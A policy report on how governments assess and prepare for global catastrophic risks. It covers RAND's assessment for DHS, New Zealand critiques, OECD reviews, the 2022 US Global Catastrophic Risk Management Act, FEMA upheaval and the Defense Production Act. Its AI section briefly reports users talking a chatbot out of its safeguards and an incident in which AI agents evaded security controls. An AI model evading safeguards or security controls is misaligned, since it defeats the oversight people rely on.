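Using two time windows also distorts the comparison between threats. A sabotage risk of 0.3 per cent a year comes to 0.6 per cent over two years and scores 2, while an accident with the same annual risk comes to 1.5 per cent over five years and scores 3. Someone reading the grid would conclude that the accident was more likely.

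A longer window does not, however, change the order of steady risks. The one that is more likely this year is also more likely over thirty years. The window matters more when a risk is growing. For example, a technological risk might start at 0.05 per cent a year and double every five years, while a natural hazard stays at 0.2 per cent a year. Over the first five years the technological risk totals about 0.3 per cent, a third of the natural one. Over thirty years it reaches about 19 per cent, more than three times the natural one. An assessment that covered only the next five years would therefore rank the two wrongly for anyone deciding on a laboratory, grain reserve or power grid that will last for decades.

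### RAND's assessment for the US government

The American assessment, which Congress required by law in 2022, covers the next thirty years. Willis and colleagues at RAND wrote it for the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA. They searched research databases for unclassified work on the six hazards Congress had chosen, and did no new modelling. For each hazard, they described the causes, possible consequences, likely changes over the next decade and ways to reduce the risk. They estimated likelihood only where they thought it feasible.

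| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | About 30 m across: one a century. About 300 m: one in 100,000 years. About 3 km: one in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.0067% a year, or about one in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen; limited on timing and global effects |
| Climate change | Warming of 2°C likely; more than 4°C less than 1% | Robust on near-term temperatures; weaker on tipping points |
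| Severe pandemics | Natural pandemics expected to increase; no overall figure | Strong for natural outbreaks; little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century from negligible to above 80% | Good on direct effects; weaker on indirect ones |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The consequences of these hazards vary as much as the evidence about them. Willis and colleagues consider 2°C of warming catastrophic for some localities and regions but not for the world. They think a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and that severe ecological damage could lead to extinction. They expect a small asteroid to cause devastation on the scale of a city.

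Even for the better-known hazards, estimates have wide margins of error. The supervolcano estimate is a minimum return period, based on 47 known eruptions and a geological record that erosion has partly erased. The Global Priorities Project's range of 30,000 to 130,000 years implies a risk between a half and a ninth of that estimate. Estimates for nuclear war vary so widely that they barely constrain the risk. One estimate is 80 per cent over a century, equivalent to 1.6 per cent a year or 38 per cent over thirty years, while the lowest are close to zero.

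Willis and colleagues therefore decided not to centre the assessment on probabilities. They thought the evidence for many of the hazards was so thin that they would have little confidence in any estimate, even one from a structured survey of experts. They also thought the hazards arose in such different ways that a single list of probabilities would hide more than it showed. Such a list could present a historical frequency for asteroid strikes and an opinion about AI as percentages, although only the first summarises a long record of events.

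The researchers also separate uncertainty that research can reduce from uncertainty about things nobody can know, such as the true chance of a nuclear war. They call the first kind "aleatory" and the second "epistemic", which is nearly the reverse of how statisticians usually use those words. They also warn against confusing low confidence with low probability. When assessors have low confidence in a finding, it could easily change in either direction.

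Instead of a ranking, they wrote what researchers call storylines, which trace each danger from cause to consequence to find points where someone could intervene. Their example is a solar storm that threatens the electricity grid. Planners can list ways to limit the harm without knowing when the next storm will come. Operators could harden equipment, or switch off parts of the grid when a warning arrives. They could also stockpile transformers, which take a long time to make, and build small local grids that keep working when the main one fails. If these measures failed, stored food would keep people alive during repairs.

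In the same exercise, Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent a supereruption. For AI, they considered response and recovery "not applicable" because the routes to catastrophe were so uncertain. That went too far, because they also describe dangers that hospitals and engineers could still respond to, such as an AI-assisted pandemic.

### What has changed in AI since 2024

Willis and colleagues saw AI mainly as making other risks worse. The nuclear scenario that worried them most was one in which a decision-support system wrongly reports an incoming attack and a leader orders retaliation. They thought AI could help someone design a pathogen or a toxin, but pointed out that making one still takes physical equipment and skill. They found too little evidence that these added dangers would lead to global catastrophe within thirty years.

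They were more dismissive of the risk of AI systems taking power from people. They found "no compelling evidence" that this could happen in the next thirty years, and described the scenarios as thought exercises. They did report surveys of AI researchers, including a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. But they treated these answers as opinions that showed the need for more research.

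This conclusion was hard to reconcile with the rest of the assessment even in 2024. If the risk from AI is deeply uncertain and the technology is changing quickly, a lack of evidence is a poor guide to the next thirty years. By the assessment's own rule, low confidence should not have reassured anyone. A hurried official could easily have concluded from "no compelling evidence" that there was no need to plan.

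The assessment is now out of date on AI. Its examples of AI failure include a lawyer who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and users who talked the chatbot out of its safeguards. It also reported that some researchers thought rapid progress was a passing phase. AI has since improved quickly at mathematics and programming, and companies now use it in their own AI research. The Hugging Face incident, though nothing like a global takeover, showed that AI agents can evade security controls in practice, and laws in California, New York and Illinois now address that possibility.

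RAND's priorities have also changed. Its global risks division now includes a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. RAND puts the rapid advance of AI first among the challenges the division is meant to address. Unlike an assessment of supervolcanoes, a thirty-year assessment of AI evidently needs revising every year or two.

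The recommendations have held up better. Willis and colleagues want governments to use comprehensive risk assessments to manage these risks, fund a coordinated research programme and expand international cooperation. They also recommend writing plans when an assessment has adequate evidence, and adapting plans to uncertainties that research will not resolve. These last two recommendations are in tension. A department that waits for adequate evidence will plan for asteroids and natural epidemics before engineered pathogens and AI, which may be the larger risks. Planning around irresolvable uncertainty is the better approach for engineered pathogens and AI.

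### The catastrophes missing from national lists

In a 2023 paper in *Risk Analysis*, the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson argued that most national risk assessments go wrong before the scoring begins, because governments leave out almost all the largest risks and seldom justify their assumptions about the rest. Using a sample set of risks, they showed that the results depend on the time horizon, the discount rate, the choice of scenario and the rule for combining likelihood with impact. Civil servants usually make these choices without consulting anyone, though they are partly value judgments.

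Boyd and Wilson tried to make the argument on terms that a finance ministry would accept. They counted only people alive at the time and discounted future harm heavily, and still found that global catastrophes deserved far more attention than their absence from risk registers implied. For example, a hypothetical catastrophe with an annual probability of 0.1 per cent that would kill a tenth of New Zealand's 5.3 million people would cause an average of 530 deaths a year, well above the country's annual road toll of about 300. If the risk is steady, discounting at 5 per cent a year roughly halves the expected deaths over thirty years, but it does the same to road deaths, so the catastrophe's expected toll remains higher.

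Officials who ask which hazards could strike New Zealand will rightly list earthquakes, tsunamis and volcanoes, since Taupō produced the world's most recent supereruption about 26,000 years ago. But they may miss a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, which might never touch the country's territory and would harm it mainly through isolation. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its refined fuel. If the ships stopped coming, farmers could not harvest crops or move food to the cities.

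Boyd and Wilson want governments to include every important risk before ranking any, and to publish their assumptions. They propose a public tool that would let citizens and experts adjust the assumptions, see how the results change and tell officials what they think. They have also called for a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, independent of the ministries that assess them. A commissioner could ask every year why nuclear war was missing from a plan, while a backbench politician is unlikely to keep asking.

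The New Zealand government now asks the public about risk. Ipsos' *2026 National Risks Public Survey* (2026) questioned 1,000 people about significant hazards. Such surveys show officials what people worry about, but don't let respondents see or challenge the risk assessment. This survey is also too small to give much local detail. It had only 105 rural respondents, so a result for rural people has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points, not counting any bias in how the sample was drawn.

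The weak point in Boyd and Wilson's case is that adding a risk to a list is easy to do badly. Britain's volcanic scenario, for example, is about aircraft. If New Zealand's register had an entry for nuclear war that covered fallout but ignored diesel supplies, it would technically meet their proposal but leave the country no better prepared.

### What OECD countries do with their assessments

In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, recommended that governments take a comprehensive, all-hazards and transboundary approach to critical risks. The recommendation covers risks of national significance, a much broader class than global catastrophes. The OECD's *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks*, published in 2026, is the second review of what countries have done in response, following one in 2018. It draws on a survey of 34 countries and on answers that governments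 gave between 2022 and 2025.

Governments have a good formal record on assessing risk. Many countries have national strategies that cover all hazards, and most have updated them since 2016. Publishing a national risk register was rare in 2016 and is now common. The OECD also found that national risk assessments give policymakers a useful overview.

The pandemic revealed what the OECD calls a clear gap in using risk analysis to decide where to invest. Governments had risk assessments but did not use them to decide which supplies to stockpile or which staff to train. The OECD also wants countries to better understand disrupted supply chains, emerging climate risks, and technological risks such as AI. It found that countries rarely practise international crisis management, which a global catastrophe would test first.

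These findings probably overstate how well these governments perform, since officials were describing their own systems. The failures they admitted, such as not connecting their assessments to their budgets, are more believable than the achievements, because few governments would falsely report a failure.

The OECD has since drafted a stronger recommendation and put it out for consultation (OECD 2026). Under the draft, countries would use their assessments to decide how to close gaps in their capabilities, and would build the capacity to handle unforeseen crises. OECD recommendations have no legal force, so this one would mainly help officials make their case to finance ministries.

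### Are the probabilities too uncertain to use?

RAND's range for the probability of nuclear war runs from negligible to above 80 per cent, and a finance minister could conclude from it that no such number should influence a budget. If a programme's benefit is proportional to the probability of the disaster, a hundredfold uncertainty about the probability makes the benefit equally uncertain. Officials can then choose a high or low estimate depending on whether they want the money.

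One reply is to work backwards from the cost. Take a food reserve that costs £100 million a year. Suppose that a severe global harvest failure would kill 500,000 people in the country, that the reserve would save a tenth of them, and that the government values each life saved at £2 million. The reserve would then be worth £100 billion if the disaster happened, and it pays for itself if the annual probability is above

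£100 million / £100 billion = 0.1 per cent

The minister now needs to know only whether the probability exceeds 0.1 per cent. Some published estimates for nuclear war are above that threshold and others are below it, so they don't show whether the reserve is justified. The estimate for a magnitude-7 eruption is higher than the threshold, at 0.18 per cent. If such an eruption would do that much damage, that risk alone could justify the reserve, and any chance of nuclear war would be a further reason to buy it. This is a practical advantage of measures that work against several hazards. But the death toll and the share of lives saved are also guesses, and if the reserve saved only one person in fifty, the threshold would rise to 0.5 per cent.

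*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) offers a way to decide when better estimates are worth paying for. The method compares the best choice a government can make now with the choice it would make if research removed the uncertainty, and Barrett illustrates it with the risk of objects hitting the Earth. In a simpler example, programme A would save 1,000 lives on average if a certain risk is high and 100 if it is low, and each is equally likely. Programme B, at the same cost, would save 400 either way. Without more information, a government should choose A, which would save 550 lives on average. If it knew the level of risk, it would choose A when the risk was high and B when it was low, saving 700 on average. Research into the risk could therefore save up to 150 more lives on average.

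If A instead saved 450 lives even when the risk was low, it would be the better choice in both cases, and research on the probability would not help with this decision. Uncertainty about the probability matters only when plausible estimates lead to different choices, so that is where the minister's objection is strongest.

Defenders of national assessments also say that governments can rank risks, test plans and find gaps without precise probabilities. This is least convincing for ranking. Assessors can rank an ordinary flood as more likely than a 3-kilometre asteroid impact because the probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude. They can't say whether nuclear war is more or less likely than an engineered pandemic when estimates for one span an enormous range and there is almost no evidence about the other. A grid that puts each risk in a single square hides this uncertainty. Showing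 each as a range across several squares would be more honest and would show readers which risks need research.

Stress tests do better because they assume the disaster has happened. An exercise on a two-month blackout can show that hospital generators would run out of fuel in a week, however likely the blackout is. The Cabinet Office reports that Britain has held its largest national pandemic exercise since Covid-19. The OECD's *Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks*, a seven-step process for highly uncertain dangers, also includes exercises to check whether the gaps planners have identified are real and whether their solutions would work.

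Looking for gaps has already changed British planning. In an update for the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK Government reported that the Cabinet Office had written an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for taking over the response from the lead department. It had also mapped existing plans and capabilities against cascading effects to find gaps. None of this required agreement on probabilities. But a thorough search will find more gaps than a government can afford to fill, and choosing between them again requires considering which disasters are likely.

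Britain's experience of Covid-19 suggests that the main problem was the choice of scenario, not the precision of the estimates. The first public risk register, in 2008, treated an influenza pandemic as one of the most serious risks to the country. The assessors were right that a pandemic was likely and would be severe, but their scenario assumed influenza, so planners prepared for a disease that behaved differently from Covid-19. A more exact estimate of the annual probability would not have exposed this mistake, but questions about a different virus might have. The government now considers all five routes by which a disease can spread.

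Britain also gave pandemics a high risk score and still was not ready, which fits the OECD's finding that assessments rarely steer investment. The OECD adds that there are few arrangements for holding officials to account over disaster risk, and that the bodies concerned generally lack the authority to change officials' behaviour. A minister who does not act on an alarming assessment will therefore seldom have to explain why, at least until the disaster happens.

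## Does a legal duty lead to preparation? The US law of 2022

Officials can shelve a risk assessment, but legislators can hold them to a duty set by statute. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the government to assess global catastrophic risk, write a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, and test the strategy in an exercise. It is probably the first national law devoted to these risks as a group. Nearly four years later, there is public evidence of work on the assessment, but none has been found for the strategy or the exercise.

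### From Portman's bill to the defence act

Senators Portman and Peters introduced their bill on 23 June 2022. The original text, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), put the President in charge and allowed 90 days to set up an interagency committee. Its members would have included senior representatives of the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, NASA, the Federal Reserve and a dozen other bodies. A representative of the President and a deputy head of FEMA would have co-chaired it.

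The House companion bill stalled in two committees, according to ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*. On 3 August, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs adopted a substitute text by Portman and Senator Alex Padilla and approved the Senate bill by voice vote, according to its *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The amended text kept the interagency committee and required the assessment to be repeated every ten years. It also turned the strategy into an annex to existing federal plans, and the Senate committee's summary gives no deadline for it. The Congressional Budget Office did not estimate the cost of carrying out the bill, including the strategy and the exercise.

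The Senate never voted on the bill by itself. LegiScan's *US SB4488* lists it as having died in the chamber after reaching the Senate calendar on 13 December. Congress instead added a revised version to the annual defence authorization act, which became law on 23 December. Congress has passed such an act every year for more than 60 years, so this was an effective route for a small measure. But its passage is weak evidence of political support, since hardly any member can have based their vote on these few pages.

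The version that passed did not provide for an interagency committee. Good Judgment's forecasting question *Will federal legislation providing for the establishment of a US interagency committee* therefore closed with the answer "No" on 1 January 2023, nine days after the Act became law.

| | Bill of June 2022 | Law of December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The President, with an interagency committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security, with the head of FEMA |
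| Risk assessment | Within a year, unclassified | Within a year, then every ten years; no rule on classification |
| Report on continuity plans | Within 180 days of the assessment, with a proposed budget | None |
| Strategy for civilians | Within a year, public | No deadline and no duty to publish |
| Implementation plan | Within 90 days of the strategy | None |
| Exercise | Within a year of the implementation plan | Within a year of the strategy's addition to federal plans |

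The change of leadership matters because the work involves many departments. A President can order the Pentagon or the Department of Energy to contribute staff and information, whereas the Secretary of Homeland Security can only ask. On the other hand, a committee representing at least 16 bodies might have met rarely and left it unclear who was to blame for any failure. Congress can also summon a Secretary to explain a missing report much more easily than it can summon a President.

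The lost deadlines probably matter more. The law as passed sets a fixed date only for the risk assessment. If each step had come on the last permitted day, the June bill would have required the strategy by December 2023, the implementation plan by March 2024, the exercise by March 2025 and a final report to Congress by March 2026.

### What the law requires

The Act is in sections 821 to 825 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code. Congress widened one of the definitions in section 821 before passing the bill. The June version limited "global catastrophic and existential threats" to those that could cause worldwide harm or extinction, while the final text also includes threats that could cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure.

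Section 822 requires the Secretary and the head of FEMA to coordinate the assessment with senior officials from 16 groups of offices, among them the State Department, the FBI, the US Geological Survey and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Senate's list included the Director of National Intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve, but the list in the U.S. Code does not. Leaving out the Director of National Intelligence is odd, because intelligence agencies hold much of what the government knows about foreign nuclear and biological weapons. The Secretary may still invite both officials, since the list ends with any other stakeholders the Secretary and the head of FEMA consider appropriate. The list also includes the head of USAID, the foreign aid agency, although the State Department took over the agency's remaining programmes in July 2025.

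Section 823 covers the report. The first was due by 23 December 2023 and the next is due ten years later. It goes to four congressional committees and must contain:

- expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences
- an analysis of the most worrying individual threats
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, however unlikely
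- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and why
- an explanation of what prevents a better assessment, and proposals for improving it

The Secretary must estimate the likelihood and consequences of individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible". The law makes no such exception for the total risk, although it is harder to estimate than its parts. Since published estimates for nuclear war alone vary so much, an honest report might give a very wide range and include the reason in the required explanation of limits.

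Ten years is also a long interval because assessments of AI go out of date quickly. A Secretary may update the assessment sooner, but the law doesn't require it.

Section 824 is the most demanding part of the law. The Secretary must add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. These plans set out how federal departments work together. FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan*, for example, guides them after an incident that needs a joint response. The annex must include a strategy for providing food, water, shelter and other basic needs, and for working with states, charities and allied countries. It must also cover public alerts when danger is rising and ways to help people manage without government relief.

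The law requires planners to assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, potentially including transport, communications, energy, health care and water. They must also assume that state and local governments are as badly hit as everyone else, or barely working, and that the emergency is too big for them to handle under ordinary disaster law. Finally, they must assume that the armed forces are fighting a war or otherwise unable to help much. Ordinary disaster plans depend on outside help, which these assumptions largely rule out. This makes section 824 a rare official attempt to plan for something worse than a large hurricane.

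Suppose 34 million people, a tenth of the population, lose their food supply for 30 days and each needs half a kilogram of dry food a day. Together they would need 17,000 tonnes a day, or 850 lorries carrying 20 tonnes each. Planners preparing for a hurricane could call on military lorries and fuel from the next state, but those writing a plan under section 824 would have to find other drivers and fuel, and specify who has the authority to send them if the state government has stopped working.

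Notes beneath section 824 of the U.S. Code set out three further duties. Within a year of the annex's addition, the head of FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy. The Secretary must report the results to Congress within another year, and must also recommend any actions and new powers that the strategy requires. Section 825 gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports.

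### What the government has delivered

| Duty | Deadline | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate an assessment with other departments | None of its own | A supporting study by RAND, released in October 2024 |
| Send the report to Congress | 23 December 2023 | No report from the Secretary found |
| Repeat the report | December 2033 | Not yet due |
| Add the civilian strategy to federal plans | None | None found |
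| Hold an exercise to test the strategy | One year after the annex | None found that tests this strategy |
| Recommend actions and powers to Congress | None | None found |
| Report to Congress on the exercise | One year after the exercise | None found |

The missing documents may exist. The law does not oblige the Secretary to publish the report, so the four committees could have received it privately. According to a 2024 FEMA list, some federal operational plans and annexes are too sensitive for public systems. The table therefore shows what outsiders can check, and members of the four committees may know more.

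RAND's study is the closest thing to a public assessment under the Act. The science and technology arm of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sponsored it, and RAND (2024) expected the analyses to help inform FEMA's response to the law. A newsletter, RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), announced the study on 31 October 2024, ten months after the Secretary's report was due. The Secretary could have sent Congress an earlier draft or a separate document. The study alone would not satisfy section 823, because it lacks the estimate for AI needed to calculate a total.

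FEMA has kept working on other annexes. In April 2025 it published a second edition of its *Federal Evacuation Support Annex* (2025), which describes how federal agencies help move people away from danger. Such help is useful before a hurricane, but evacuees need somewhere to go that has food, power and a functioning government, and section 824 requires planners to consider a catastrophe in which such places are scarce.

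The exercises are easier to track. Every two years FEMA runs a National Level Exercise with thousands of participants. The 2024 scenario was a large hurricane in Hawaii, complicated by cyberattacks in Guam, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026). The current exercise began in April 2026 and will end in 2027. In its scenario, a terrorist organisation uses cyberattacks to damage critical infrastructure. The participants include Colorado, one FEMA region and the trade association for electricity companies.

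The current scenario partly resembles the one in the Act, because infrastructure fails. But the exercise's published objectives concern cybersecurity, information sharing and coordinating resources, and do not include feeding people for weeks without state governments or the military. An exercise also counts under the Act only if it tests the strategy in the annex, so the annex would have to be written first. FEMA could still add a relevant test before the exercise ends, for example by asking how Colorado would manage if neighbouring states had no fuel to spare.

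These exercises are evidence that a legal duty can work. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, Congress required FEMA by law to hold national exercises at least every two years. FEMA has held one in every even-numbered year since 2014, although it cancelled most of the 2020 exercise because of Covid-19. The law doesn't fully explain this record, because the government was already running similar exercises before 2006. Still, a recurring deadline makes a missed exercise obvious, whereas the civilian strategy can stay unwritten for years without missing a deadline.

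It is much harder to tell whether the exercises have made the country better prepared, because the government doesn't publish the results. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that FEMA had no formal way to track the lessons. DHS has since introduced one, with timetables for completing reviews after disasters. But the Congressional Research Service warns that the benefits may be lost unless someone is accountable for acting on the results.

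### Turmoil at FEMA

President Trump has suggested dissolving FEMA in its current form and wants the states to do more. His administration's upheaval at the agency began in 2025, so it cannot explain why the report to Congress, due in 2023, might have been late. But it could well affect the strategy and the exercise.

FEMA was already busy with other emergencies. In 2023 it helped with 84 emergencies and major disasters declared by the President, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). Over 2022 and 2023 it also deployed 11 times to incidents outside ordinary disaster law. While planners are responding to a disaster such as a flood, they aren't working on plans for a catastrophe such as the collapse of the food supply.

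FEMA then cut its staff. GAO found that the agency had done so without considering the effect on future disasters and had no strategic workforce plan, as Newhouse (2026) reported in August in *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response*. In September a federal judge ruled that a plan to halve the workforce violated protections Congress had written into law, according to Williams (2026) in *Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half was unlawful*.

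FEMA (2026) disputes that it is unready. On 1 June 2026 it had fewer than 3,700 incident staff working on disasters, compared with more than 6,100 a year earlier, and its number of available responders was the second highest in five years. Nearly 98 per cent of its reservists had accepted new two-year terms. These responder figures are reassuring about the hurricane season, but they don't show how many people, if any, are writing plans for a catastrophe.

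Money for state and local preparation is also in dispute. In March 2026 state emergency managers reviewed four lawsuits over three FEMA grant programmes, according to their national association, NEMA (2026). One concerned the administration's decision to end a programme that helps communities protect infrastructure. A federal court had ordered the administration to reverse that decision in December 2025. States are unlikely to hire planners or buy generators in reliance on a grant that may not arrive.

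The FEMA Review Council, a panel that Trump created, recommended large changes to disaster aid and to grants for reducing risk in its final report of 7 May 2026. CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access* (2026) reports an analysis that found the overhaul would limit survivors' access to aid and shift the burden to state and local agencies. One can reasonably argue that states should pay more for most floods and storms. But in the catastrophe that section 824 describes, the states are barely functioning, so the strategy would have to plan for a federal government that can take over from them.

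In the opinion article *Last Chance*, Richardson (2026), a former acting head of FEMA, describes a leaked memo under which the agency would wind down routine disaster aid within six months. This might help FEMA's remaining staff concentrate on events that no state can handle, but they would also lose much of their practice, since people learn to run supply lines and shelters by doing it several times a year.

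Richardson doubts that the plan will succeed, but wants deeper cuts. He thinks that about 1,000 people could perform the seven or eight essential tasks that the law requires of FEMA headquarters, which now has about 6,000. An agency reduced to its statutory duties should keep those in the 2022 Act, but an official drawing up the list could easily leave them out if they had never seen an annex, a budget line or an office for catastrophic risk.

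Congress's own proposals range from making FEMA an independent cabinet-level agency to abolishing it and giving the states block grants. If FEMA left DHS, the Secretary would still have to give Congress the report and strategy the Act requires, but the people best able to write them would no longer work for the Secretary. If Congress abolished FEMA, it would have to assign the exercise to another agency or let the duty lapse.

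### A model for other countries?

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation that works on global risks in the Spanish-speaking world, recommends that countries there consider laws similar to the Act. In the United States, the executive director of Global Shield cited the Act in testimony to a Senate committee about the Defense Production Act, a separate law on industrial supplies for national defence (Brown, 2025). The Act helps advocates in such hearings because, by passing it, Congress accepted that global catastrophic risks need planning.

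The law's text also deserves some of this praise. It names six kinds of extreme threat, so an official can't satisfy section 823 by assessing only floods and storms. By comparison, Britain's public register has no scored entry for AI, and a draft New Zealand briefing on resilience left out global catastrophes. The American law's 30-year horizon is also far longer than Britain's two or five years. The planning assumptions in section 824 are better still, because they rule out the usual expectation that help will come from elsewhere.

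Critics can object that the Act has no dedicated money, no penalty and nobody permanently responsible for it. The lack of money is a weak objection where only paperwork is concerned. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026) puts federal appropriations for disaster assistance at $580.5 billion or more over the 11 fiscal years to 2025, or about $53 billion a year. Ten planners might cost $2 million a year, roughly 20 minutes of spending at that rate. FEMA could find this sum without a special appropriation if its leaders cared about the work. The lack of money becomes a serious obstacle only when a strategy recommends buying something, such as food stores or spare transformers, which the Act does not fund.

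The lack of a penalty is a weakness, though it is normal for laws that require reports. A citizen would probably struggle to sue over a late report, since American courts expect a plaintiff to show a concrete injury. The ruling on FEMA's staff relied on a stronger kind of law. Congress had limited what the executive could do to the agency, so a judge could compare the planned cuts with that limit. A court would find it much harder to enforce a duty to write a strategy when the law sets no deadline. Enforcement therefore depends on the four committees, whose members can hold hearings, ask GAO to investigate or withhold money.

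The third complaint is only half right, because the Act does name an owner. But Secretaries and heads of FEMA change, and neither has an office that exists to do this work. The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* found that DHS had no office responsible for assessing risk across the whole homeland security system. An official told the OECD that leaders may avoid new responsibilities that come without resources, because they could be blamed for failure. This is one official's view, but it describes a Secretary's position under the Act fairly well.

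FEMA's best-known public risk tool also suggests that the law has not yet changed how the agency works. The National Risk Index, which compares risk across American counties and neighbourhoods, covers 18 natural hazards but not nuclear war, pandemics or AI. Admittedly, FEMA began developing it in 2016 to help communities plan for local disasters, and a worldwide famine would be hard to score by county. But DHS told GAO that it had no plans to update the index's data, so FEMA is not keeping even its work on familiar hazards current.

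A country that copied the Act could keep its assumptions but set a deadline for the strategy, require a public version and create a small permanent office. Congress could also amend the Act to restore the one-year deadline from the June 2022 bill. That would automatically set deadlines for the exercise and the report on its results.

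## Do emergency powers and continuity plans work in the worst cases?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security coordinate reports, but it doesn't let anyone tell a factory whose order to fill first. Older laws do, so Global Shield has tried to adapt existing emergency statutes, chiefly the Defense Production Act of 1950 in the United States and the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 in Australia. This strategy is practical because legislators have already accepted that governments need such powers. However, both laws mainly redirect what companies can already supply, and after a global catastrophe that might be very little.

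### How the Defense Production Act works

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in response to the Korean War (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). The Act once also covered labour disputes and consumer loans, but Congress let those powers expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and three titles remain.

Under Title I, a company must accept an agency's priority-rated order and fill it before unrated ones. Suppose a factory makes 100 generators a month and has a backlog of 300. A rated order for 50 goes first and delays every other customer by about two weeks, but it doesn't increase the factory's output. Title I also lets the President allocate a scarce material across the civilian market, after finding that it is essential to national defence and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship.

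Title III is the part of the Act that adds production capacity. It lets the government lend companies money, guarantee their loans, give them subsidies, buy their goods or promise to buy them later. Such a promise can persuade a company to build a production line it would otherwise consider too risky. But a new factory usually takes years to build, so work has to begin long before the emergency.

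Title VII contains definitions and several smaller powers. It allows the government to demand information from companies, recruit executives into an emergency reserve, and approve voluntary agreements that let competitors cooperate without breaking antitrust law. Under such an agreement, fuel suppliers could share tankers and agree which hospitals to serve first, which might otherwise look like illegally dividing the market.

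The Defense Production Act is an all-hazards law because it defines "national defense" broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the term covers energy, homeland security, stockpiling, emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, as well as military production. Presidents Trump and Biden both used the Act during the Covid-19 pandemic.

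Spending has grown with the definition. Congress gave the Act's fund about $952 million over the ten fiscal years to 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. The Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion for 2027, nearly 32 times that ten-year total. Most of the items it lists are military, including $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions, so the request doesn't show that preparations to feed or treat civilians have grown similarly.

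### Global Shield's five proposals

Jared Brown, Global Shield's executive director, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that plans for every kind of catastrophe rely on the Defense Production Act (DPA). In *The DPA and Preparing the Nation for Global Catastrophic Risk*, Brown also warned that these plans often assume companies can produce whatever the government orders. In such plans, an agency identifies a shortage, writes that it will use the Act, and hopes industry can respond. Brown made five proposals, and a House bill, H.R. 7688, covers much of the same agenda.

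| Global Shield's proposal | What H.R. 7688 would do |
|---|---|
| Renew and modernise the Act | Extend most powers to September 2031 |
| Make voluntary agreements simpler | No such change in the Congressional Research Service's account |
| Revive the executive reserve | Let agencies train outside experts and call them into government during an emergency |
| Strengthen the committee that coordinates use of the Act | Give it an executive director and oversight of both Title I and Title III |
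| Create a secure registry of all uses | Create a dashboard of all actions by federal agencies |

The voluntary agreements are probably the most useful of these in a catastrophe, because they let companies plan together before anything goes wrong. But they are slow to set up. FEMA's agreement with medical suppliers took effect in August 2020, five months after the President declared Covid-19 a national emergency. Some of the delay protects the public, because officials have to check that companies are not using the agreement to fix prices. The best way to keep that check and still act quickly would be to negotiate agreements for fuel, food and transformers in advance.

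The executive reserve dates from the Cold War. Its members were business people who trained with an agency and would join it in a war or disaster. Agencies later closed it. During Covid-19, FEMA concluded that it might have had too few trained staff to manage the Act. Nadia Schadlow of the Hudson Institute makes a similar complaint about the offices that run the Act. A reserve could supply trained staff, but an executive on loan from a glove manufacturer might help decide which glove manufacturer gets a contract. The bill also doesn't define the "unique expertise" that would qualify someone to join.

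The committee's history shows that a reform can become law without being fully carried out. Congress created the committee in 2009 to coordinate use of the Act across government and told the President to appoint an executive director, but no President ever did. In 2014 Congress dropped the requirement and narrowed the committee's reports to Title I. H.R. 7688 would give the job to the director of the Office of Management and Budget, who has real power over other departments but already has a very heavy workload.

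A useful registry would be hard to build. Brown notes that the Defense Department reportedly uses Title I hundreds of thousands of times a year, mostly for routine military purchases. If the registry listed these uses without sorting them, members of Congress would struggle to find the unusual orders that deserve attention. An enemy could also use a complete public list to learn which parts the armed forces lack, which is presumably why Brown asked for a secure registry.

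### Powers that keep expiring

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers lapsed on 30 September 2025. In *Defense Production Act Lapse*, the law firm Haynes Boone wrote that the loss of authority over priority orders probably had the widest effect on government contractors. Lawyers writing for Inside Government Contracts described the status of those powers, and of the funding powers under Title III, as uncertain.

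Congress revived the powers in November 2025, but only until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defence act then extended them to 30 September, according to the service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending bill, set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), extended them again to 11 December 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the bill passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and became law on 2 September.

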